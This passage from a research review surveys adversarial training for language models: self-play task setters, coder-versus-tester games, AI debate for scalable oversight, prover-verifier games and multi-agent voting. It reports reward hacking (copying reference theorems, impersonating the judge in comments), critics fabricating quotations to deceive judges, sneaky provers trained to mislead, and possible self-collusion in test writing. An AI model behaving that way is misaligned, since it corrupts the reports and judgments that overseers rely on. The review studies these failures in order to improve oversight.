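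When a filter removes only some of the invalid programs, test accuracy can give little warning of the damage. When the filter let through 5 per cent of invalid programs, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its real accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy hardly moved. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20 per cent, but only 0.004 at 40 per cent.

In another run, the researchers filtered strictly for 150 steps and then let through 5 per cent. Accuracy ended at 0.481, against 0.686 with strict filtering throughout. Oddly, letting through 5 per cent from the start gave 0.668, so individual runs probably vary a good deal.

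These results weaken the case against 1 − p. A setter with that reward did no obvious harm once every task had a definite answer. But it ran short of useful tasks. Late in the strictly filtered training, fewer than 1 per cent of its proposals entered the training pool, and progress stalled. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to the requirement that tasks suit the solver's ability, not to the check for definite answers. Their experiment shows that filtering matters more than the rewards they tried. It doesn't show whether opposition is useful, because they didn't test a setter whose reward was independent of the solver's failures.

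### Paying the setter for progress

Two tasks can be equally difficult and teach different things. If a solver's success rate p is one half on both a spelling puzzle and an algebra problem, a reward of 1 − p or p(1 − p) gives the setter the same amount for each, even if the goal is to improve at algebra. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead rewards the setter according to the direction in which a task would move the solver.

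The method computes two gradients, lists of numbers that describe how a small training step would change each of the solver's weights. One, g, comes from a correct solution to the new task. The other, h, comes from correct solutions to a few reference problems that represent the goal. A small step of size η on the new task lowers the error on the reference problems by about

η × (g · h)

where g · h multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The setter's reward is this product divided by the lengths of both lists, which is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the task moves the solver straight towards the goal, 0 if the movement is unrelated, and −1 if it leads directly away. In a model with only two weights, suppose h is (1, 0), the algebra problem has g = (3, 0) and the spelling puzzle has g = (0, 3). The algebra problem then earns 1 and the puzzle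 earns 0.

The setter gets this reward only for tasks that the solver sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Within that range, the setter's and solver's objectives mostly agree.

The researchers tested the method with programming tasks on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, using 32 mathematics problems as the reference. They compared it with the difficulty reward from Absolute Zero, an earlier self-play system, which is 1 − p whenever p is between 0 and 1.

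| Setter's reward | Coding average | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| None, only the solver trained | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Difficulty | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Direction of progress | 58.4 | 50.4 |

The difficulty reward improved coding by 1.9 points over no setter reward and did not improve mathematics. The comparison is rough because the version without a setter reward was run once and the others three times. The coding gain is larger than the effect Wei and colleagues found, but small compared with the 8.4 points from training the solver alone.

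CompassPlay did best on both averages. Its lead in mathematics is less certain, because its three runs differed by several points and the reference problems provided information about mathematics that was not available with the difficulty reward. Its lead in coding is easier to credit to the method, since the reference set contained no coding problems.

A setter with a helpful goal can still exploit its reward. In a second experiment, on proving theorems, the reference was the proof of a theorem that the setter could see. The setter learned to copy that theorem with the names changed, because a copy moves the solver in exactly the right direction. By iteration 75, 96 per cent of its eligible proposals were near copies. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a measure of novelty, which is zero for an exact copy. With this change, CompassPlay solved as many theorems as the difficulty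 reward did in 150 iterations, using 40 per cent less computing time. Each method was run only once, however.

### A tester that tries to break the code

The same question about incentives applies to software tests. A unit test runs a function on one input and checks the output. A tester rewarded whenever code fails could write tests that require wrong outputs.

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains separate models as coder and tester. The coder writes several solutions to a problem, and the tester reads each one and writes five tests aimed at its weaknesses. A reference solution checks every test. If the tester predicted the wrong output, the system substitutes the correct one, so a correct program never fails because of the tester's mistake.

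The coder's reward is its pass rate. The tester's reward is

½ × share of tests that are valid + ½ × difficulty

If a problem has no earlier failures on record, difficulty is 1 minus the coder's pass rate. Otherwise it is (old − new + 1)/2, where "old" is the pass rate on stored tests that earlier solutions failed and "new" is the rate on the latest tests. If four of five tests are valid and the coder passes 90 per cent of the old tests and half of the new ones, difficulty is 0.7 and the tester earns 0.75. Five valid tests that the coder passes easily would earn it 0.725, which is only slightly less, so the opposition is quite mild.

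The stored tests form a "Mistake Book." Each test has a count that goes up when a solution fails it and down when one passes, and the system deletes the test when its count reaches zero. The coder's reward averages its pass rates on old and new tests, so it can't do well by fixing the latest bug and bringing back an earlier one. This resembles training against all past opponents in a game rather than only the newest.

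The table gives the coder's average score on three programming benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 60.8 | 68.4 |
| Fixed tests from the dataset | 56.2 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| One model in both roles, tester can't see the code | 55.9 | 64.7 | 70.4 |
| Code-A1 | 57.0 | 66.2 | 70.7 |

Code-A1 scored highest at every model size, but it beat training on fixed tests by only 0.7, 1.0 and 0.4 points. In a further experiment on the smallest model, the researchers trained a new coder on a fixed set of tests written by the finished tester. This coder scored 56.75, against 56.95 for the one trained with the live tester. Most of the small benefit evidently came from better tests, and hardly any from a tester that kept responding to the coder. Adversarial training was still useful, since it had produced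 the tester that wrote those tests.

Removing one part at a time from the smallest model's training lowered its scores. The coder scored 55.8 without the Mistake Book and 55.0 with a tester that couldn't see the code. A tester that can see the code can aim at a particular mistake. In one problem, the coder had to list every set of three numbers with a given sum, without repeats. Its program passed all the dataset's tests but mishandled repeated numbers. The trained tester exposed the fault with inputs such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1.

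Changing the weights in the tester's reward tests the effect of opposition more directly. A tester rewarded only for valid tests wrote trivial ones, and the coder learned less. Training became unstable when the reward was only for difficulty. A combined score for the validity of the tester's tests and the share of planted faults they caught fell from 7.14 to 3.94, barely above the untrained model's 3.63. The tester clearly needed some reward for finding faults, but that reward didn't have to depend on making the coder fail.

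### When one model writes both the code and the tests

A single model in both roles might collude with itself by writing easy tests for its own code. Suppose the coder passes a share q of the tests and a share V of them are valid. With no old failures on record, Code-A1's two rewards add up to

q + ½V + ½(1 − q) = ½ + ½V + ½q

This total rises with q. If every test is valid, a model that collected both rewards would get 1.5 when its code passes every test and 1.25 when it passes half. By writing easy tests, it would gain more reward as coder than it would lose as tester.

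Whether the tester and coder collude depends on how training uses the rewards. If the method compares each set of tests only with other sets of tests, the coder's gains don't count in the tester's favour, and the incentive to collude is much weaker. Wang, Yan and colleagues treat collusion as the main reason for using two models, but they didn't train a single model that could read its own code. Their single-model version hid the code from the tester to prevent collusion, so it shows how much this precaution hurts performance rather than how serious collusion is.

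The precaution seems to hurt performance only slightly in larger models. At 7 billion parameters, the single model scored 0.3 points lower than Code-A1 on coding. Its tests caught 55.6 per cent of planted faults, compared with 53.1 per cent for Code-A1's, although fewer of its tests were valid.

### A tester that separates right code from wrong

CURE changes the tester's goal. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, use one model in both roles. For each problem it writes 16 solutions and 16 tests. The dataset supplies some tests that are known to be correct, and a solution counts as right if it passes all of those. The tester's reward for each new test is then

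if every right solution passes: the number of wrong solutions that fail
otherwise: minus the number of wrong solutions that pass

Suppose six of the 16 solutions are right and ten are wrong. A test that passes all six right solutions and fails seven of the wrong ones scores 7. A test that fails a right solution and passes four wrong ones scores −4. A test that every solution passes scores 0, and so does a test that every solution fails. The tester therefore gets a positive score only for a test that passes every right solution and fails at least one wrong one.

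The coder's reward depends only on the dataset's tests, so the tester can't change it by writing harder or easier ones. The two roles therefore gain nothing by colluding and don't really compete, and the tester just learns from the coder's mistakes.

The table shows the paper's results averaged over five programming benchmarks. For the last column, the model writes 16 solutions and 16 tests, then submits the solution that passes the most tests.

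| Base model | Correct tests | First solution correct | Best of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.3% → 60.0% | 30.2% → 34.5% | 36.5% → 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 40.2% → 82.9% | 35.8% → 42.1% | 45.2% → 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.4% → 78.5% | 63.4% → 64.9% | 69.0% → 70.8% |

The tests improved far more than the code. Better tests help when the model is used, so the last column rose more than the one before it. Qwen3-4B, which already reasoned at length before answering, gained the least in coding.

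Wang, Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler reward that gave 1 to any test that every correct solution passed. Wrong solutions then passed correct tests 42.2 per cent of the time, compared with 36.5 per cent under the full reward. This agrees with the Code-A1 result when the tester was rewarded only for validity. A tester needs a reward for catching faults, and CURE provides one without setting the tester against the coder.

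No experiment has compared the two rewards fairly. The Code-A1 paper tests CURE's released models, and its own 7-billion-parameter coder beats CURE's 14-billion one by 70.7 to 68.1. But CURE started from a general model, while Code-A1 started from one specialised in programming that already scored 68.4 before Code-A1's training. That is higher than CURE's finished model, so the result is almost no evidence about the rewards. At writing tests, CURE's model based on Qwen3-4B had the best combined score, 21.3 against 19.7 for Code-A1's largest model, but it too had a different starting point.

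The methods also need different data. Code-A1 requires a correct solution to every training problem, while CURE requires some correct tests but no solutions. An engineer may therefore choose between them based on the data available, before considering which reward is better.

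## Do opposing advocates help a judge find the truth?

A program can check whether code passes a test, but many other questions have no such check. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who may know less than they do chooses between them. Debate has helped most when the debaters had read something the judge hadn't. The benefit was smaller and less reliable when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

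### Why a lie should be hard to defend

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models through debate. Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so the game is zero-sum and self-play can train both sides. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

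The method assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. The judge can't count them all, but Alice also has to say how many there are in each half of the range. If the two counts add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to the wrong half, Alice divides it again, and after about 20 divisions they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add and check whether that number is prime.

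In theory, debate can greatly extend what a limited judge can settle. A judge who can do only quick calculations can settle problems whose right answers have short proofs (the class NP) by checking one advocate's evidence. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took (the class PSPACE).

The debater arguing for the truth doesn't always have the advantage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, which are long chains of reasoning with an error that the opponent can locate only by guessing. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that on questions such as which immigration policy is better, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie win. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) points out that a debater that sincerely believes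 the wrong answer isn't lying, and might argue as well as its opponent.

### When the judge hasn't read the text

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer and the judge may ask it questions. Researchers usually have the model defend the wrong answer half the time.

Early debates between people, with only one or two turns, didn't significantly help judges answer questions about a story they couldn't read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used longer debates on the same kind of question, in which debaters could quote the story and judges could ask questions. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were people, but not when they were GPT-4. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in the human consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant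 evidence.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debates between language models helped judges answer questions correctly. The debaters read a science-fiction story of around 7,000 tokens and argued before a judge, who could not see the story and had to choose between two answers. A program marked which of the debaters' quotations matched the text, so the judge could trust that those were genuine. Debate and consultancy both had three rounds and the same word limit. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate, 78 per cent with consultancy and 60 per cent with no help. For language-model judges, the figures were 76, 54 and 48 per cent.

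The researchers also made the advocates more persuasive by having them write several versions of each argument and keeping the version that another model found most convincing. This made judges more accurate with debate and less accurate with consultancy. In debate, persuasiveness helped the advocate of the right answer more than the advocate of the wrong one.

The consultancy scores for language models partly reflect a gullible judge. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael notes that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time. If the consultant is wrong half the time, such a judge can be right at most 60 per cent of the time, because even if it believed every correct consultant, it would also believe 80 per cent of the incorrect ones.

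*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a calibrated judge, whose stated confidence matched how often it was right. Training the debaters by self-play raised the judge's accuracy by about 4 per cent, but training consultants brought no significant gain.

Forcing a consultant to defend a wrong answer also makes consultancy easy for debate to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) discusses two fairer alternatives. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. In double consultancy, two consultants defend opposite answers separately, so the judge hears both sides but no rebuttals. If debate does better than double consultancy, the rebuttals must be useful.

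### Judges who already have an opinion

Two later studies asked people about facts they might already have wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covered little-known technologies, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The table shows judges' accuracy before and after they heard the arguments. For the story experiment, the "before" figure comes from separate judges who had no help.

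| Question | Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden story | People | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Hidden story | Language models | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| COVID-19 | People | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Little-known technologies | People | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The two groups started ten points apart. With only two possible answers, people who were confused by the debate and guessed at random would also have risen from 41 to about 50 per cent. The debate group's percentages match 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after. If the sample was 92 people, 57.6 per cent isn't clearly better than chance.

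Carro and colleagues found mixed results with language-model judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though this drop wasn't statistically significant. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote outperformed a single human judge, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

### When nothing is hidden

In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weak language models as judges on mathematics, coding and logic, and on questions about texts the judges couldn't read. Debate beat consultancy on all these tasks when the researchers randomly chose which answer the consultant argued for. But debate consistently beat having the judge answer alone only on the questions about hidden texts. Much of the benefit in the story experiments may therefore have come from debaters finding the right passage.

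In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions under which debate helps without hidden information. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another copy criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which weights performance on right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge that approves everything does badly. Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points over open consultancy for three of the five model pairs, although one of those gains was only 7 points with a simpler prompt. It made no significant difference for the other two pairs.

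Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. A single critique produced almost all of the improvement, and further rounds added nothing measurable. With only five pairs, these conditions remain a plausible hypothesis.

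However, this critic could agree with the solution. In the online discussion *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers accept that their form of debate isn't adversarial, so their results support using an independent second opinion more than they support using opposing advocates.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared opposition with cooperation more directly, using 620 difficult questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In debate, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In the collaborative version, the models looked for the point on which their disagreement depended, and each could adopt the other's answer. The judges were two much weaker models.

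| Help for the judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Collaboration | 62.1% |

Debate did worse than two separate advocates who never replied to each other, so the exchange seems to have confused the judges here. Collaboration did better, but the judges contributed little to it. The two models agreed in at least 96 per cent of cases, and the judge nearly always accepted their shared answer. A judge who always followed the stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6 per cent.

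The rules may explain part of the gap. A model that changes its answer after seeing the other side's argument gives the judge useful evidence, but the debate rules didn't allow models to switch. Collaboration also relies on the models being honest, whereas debate is supposed to work even if they aren't. With stronger judges, debate was ahead by about 3 points. None of the models was trained under either arrangement, so the experiment compares instructions rather than training incentives.

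### Training against a judge

An opponent may matter more during training, when a model has thousands of chances to learn a judge's weaknesses. The 2018 paper "AI Safety via Debate" tested a simple form of debate in which a classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from a few of its pixels. With six pixels, the classifier was right 88.9 per cent of the time when debaters chose the pixels and 59.4 per cent of the time when they were chosen at random. The experiment did not compare debate with a single advocate.

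*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a forum post, repeats the experiment with both debate and consultancy. When the judge's weights stayed fixed, a consultant that searched harder for convincing evidence gave correct answers less often, on all six sets of images. Debaters' answers stayed about as accurate however hard they searched. But debate never beat a consultant that revealed parts of the image at random by more than 2.9 per cent. Once the judge could train on the evidence that each method produced, debate and consultancy worked about equally well. In this experiment, the opponent mainly stopped the first agent from exploiting the judge's errors.

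*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit with language models. One model plays both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who argues that her solution is wrong. The judge, a smaller model with fixed weights, reads both and votes eight times. If six votes go to Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. In the comparison run, Alice presents her solution to the judge without Bob.

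Without Bob, Alice learned to win by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, she did this in about 90 per cent of her solutions, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. Bob raised that peak only slightly, from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, while a model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3. Avoiding the later decline is more valuable than the higher peak, because someone without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

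Debate took more training steps to reach its peak, but extra steps would not have helped the comparison run, whose accuracy was already falling. The experiment covered only mathematics, where every problem has a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues warn that on more subjective questions, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. In early runs he wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers had to limit him to 150 words or fewer. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward trained him to attack them anyway. With an even weaker judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution, and letting Alice reply partly repaired the damage. In a similar experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells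 and colleagues found that the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to deceive the judge.

The evidence is less clear on whether the critic has to keep learning. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that frozen critics gave results similar to or worse than those with no critic. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* imitated training by selecting the best of many drafts. It found that a round of criticism improved the solver's accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

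### A prover that tries to deceive the verifier

Prover-verifier games train the judge as well as the advocates. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), researchers at OpenAI used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. The judge is a small model, called the verifier, that learns to predict whether a written solution is correct. A "helpful" prover earns reward when the verifier accepts its correct solutions, and a "sneaky" prover earns reward when the verifier accepts its incorrect ones. The verifier then trains on solutions from both provers, and the cycle repeats.

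The sneaky prover produces convincing mistakes that rarely appear in ordinary solutions. To persuade a verifier trained on many of them, the helpful prover has to make its reasoning easy to check.

The researchers wanted readable solutions because training a model only for correct answers had made its solutions harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking them. As the game progressed, the helpful prover became more accurate and people became better at checking its solutions, even though only the small verifier had checked solutions during training. People became worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions, so the method also produces a model that is good at misleading people and should not be deployed.

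Training for readability as well as correctness produced a less accurate model than training for correctness alone. The method also requires problems with known answers, both to train the verifier and to decide which prover to reward, whereas debate is intended for questions without known answers.

### Models that discuss a problem with each other

Researchers also use "debate" for a different method, in which several models answer a question, read one another's reasoning, revise their answers and usually finish with a vote. This method is cooperative because there is no outside judge and no model gains from another's failure.

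Most of debate's advantage over a single model comes from having several answers. If nine models each have an independent 70 per cent chance of being right on a question with two options, the majority is right 90 per cent of the time, without any discussion. The benefit shrinks if the models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), voting alone raised a small Qwen model's average accuracy over seven tests from 72.1 to 76.9 per cent. The paper concludes that voting accounts for most of the improvement earlier work had credited to debate.

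The fairest test gives both methods the same number of answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared three agents discussing a question over three rounds with a majority vote among nine independent answers, using 23 models. Discussion had no advantage over voting. Almost all of its benefit came from the first exchange, after which the accuracy of mixed teams rose from 84.6 to 87.2 per cent. It then stayed flat through five rounds. Teams of different models corrected 63.7 per cent of wrong majorities, compared with 42.9 per cent for teams of identical models.

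Discussion can also make good answers worse. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested teams of identical small models. Some agents adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5 per cent of the time, and the group sometimes voted down a correct answer that one member had already found. The teams used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as models that revised their own answers alone, and were no more accurate. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) also found that accuracy fell when agents held more rounds of discussion before voting.

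Discussion does sometimes beat a majority vote. *MADIAVE* (2025) tested GPT-4o on inferring product attributes that a listing implies but doesn't state. With ten calls to the model for each method, discussion scored 87.9 per cent and a majority vote 86.7. Averages can also hide differences between questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that discussion helped on many questions and hurt on almost as many, so its net gain over voting was small.

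### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

People have long assigned someone to argue against a plan to improve group decisions. A devil's advocate criticises the group's favoured plan. In dialectical inquiry, someone also argues for a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that, in past research, both techniques worked better than relying on expert advice without conflict.

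In 1986 David Schweiger and colleagues compared these techniques with groups that tried to reach consensus, and found that both kinds of structured conflict led to better recommendations. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to work together again, which could matter for a real team that has to carry out its decision.

Studies of ordinary workplaces are less favourable to conflict. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) combined the results of many studies and found that teams with more disagreement about their work tended to perform worse. The disagreement may not have caused the poor results, because a failing team has more to argue about. De Dreu and Weingart also cite evidence that the benefits of disagreement disappear quickly as conflict becomes more intense. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018), which combines data from 78 articles,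 describes four decades of inconsistent findings on disagreement among managers.

Sincere disagreement seems to work better than assigned disagreement. In 2002 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied groups' tendency to look mainly for information that supported their first choice. An appointed devil's advocate reduced this bias, but members who really disagreed reduced it more. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a sincere dissenter also prompted more original ideas than someone assigned to disagree.

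One likely reason an appointed critic helps less than a sincere dissenter is that the critic would object whatever the facts were, so the group can learn only from the critic's arguments. A sincere member's disagreement is itself evidence that the group may be wrong. Sincere dissenters may also argue better, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found for language models. This is a reason to let AI debaters choose their answers, though if two models choose the same wrong answer, the judge will hear no opposing case.

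### When rival advocates reveal more than one investigator

Economists have worked out conditions under which a decision-maker should rely on biased advocates. In 1986 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied advocates who can withhold facts but can't lie. Suppose a seller can prove a car's quality on a scale from 1 to 10. A sceptical buyer assumes the worst of a seller who offers no proof, so the owner of a 10 reveals it. The best car among the silent sellers is then a 9, so its owner gains by revealing that too, and so on down the scale. A buyer who reasons this way learns the truth from one biased seller.

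A trusting buyer doesn't draw these conclusions and can benefit from a second advocate. Suppose two advocates know all the facts, and any decision that is better for one is worse for the other. If the buyer is about to make a decision that the facts don't support, one of the advocates would be better off with the correct decision and so gains by revealing the facts.

The argument fails if both advocates prefer the same mistake. Two arms makers may expose every flaw in each other's weapons, but neither will show that the buyer doesn't need a weapon. The argument also fails if advocates can invent evidence. The story experiments prevented this by verifying quotations, but Bob invented quotations in the mathematics experiment.

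In 1999 Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole gave another reason to use advocates, based on the cost of motivating people to look for evidence. Suppose a policy could be changed in two ways, A and B. A search for evidence in favour of either change costs 1 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The decision-maker adopts a change if there is evidence for it and none for the other, and otherwise leaves the policy as it is. The decision-maker can't see how hard anyone searched, so pay can depend only on the decision.

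An investigator who is paid whenever the policy changes has a 40 per cent chance of payment after searching on one side. Searching on both sides raises this only to 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48 per cent, because evidence for B can cancel evidence for A. The second search costs 1 and adds 0.08 to the chance of payment, so the payment must be at least 1/0.08 = 12.5 to make that search worthwhile. The average cost is then 0.48 × 12.5 = 6.

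Now suppose that one advocate is paid only if the policy changes to A, and another only if it changes to B. If both search, each wins 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 per cent of the time. A payment of 1/0.24, or about 4.17, is enough to make searching worthwhile, so the average cost is 1 for each advocate and 2 in total. The two advocates find the same evidence as the investigator for a third of the cost.

This advantage disappears if the decision-maker can pay for evidence directly. Paying one investigator 2.5 for each piece of evidence found, whichever side it supports, also costs 2 on average. Advocates also have a reason to hide evidence against their own side. Their advantage is therefore clearest when the decision-maker can reward only the final verdict, as in debate training, and each side can uncover what the other hides.
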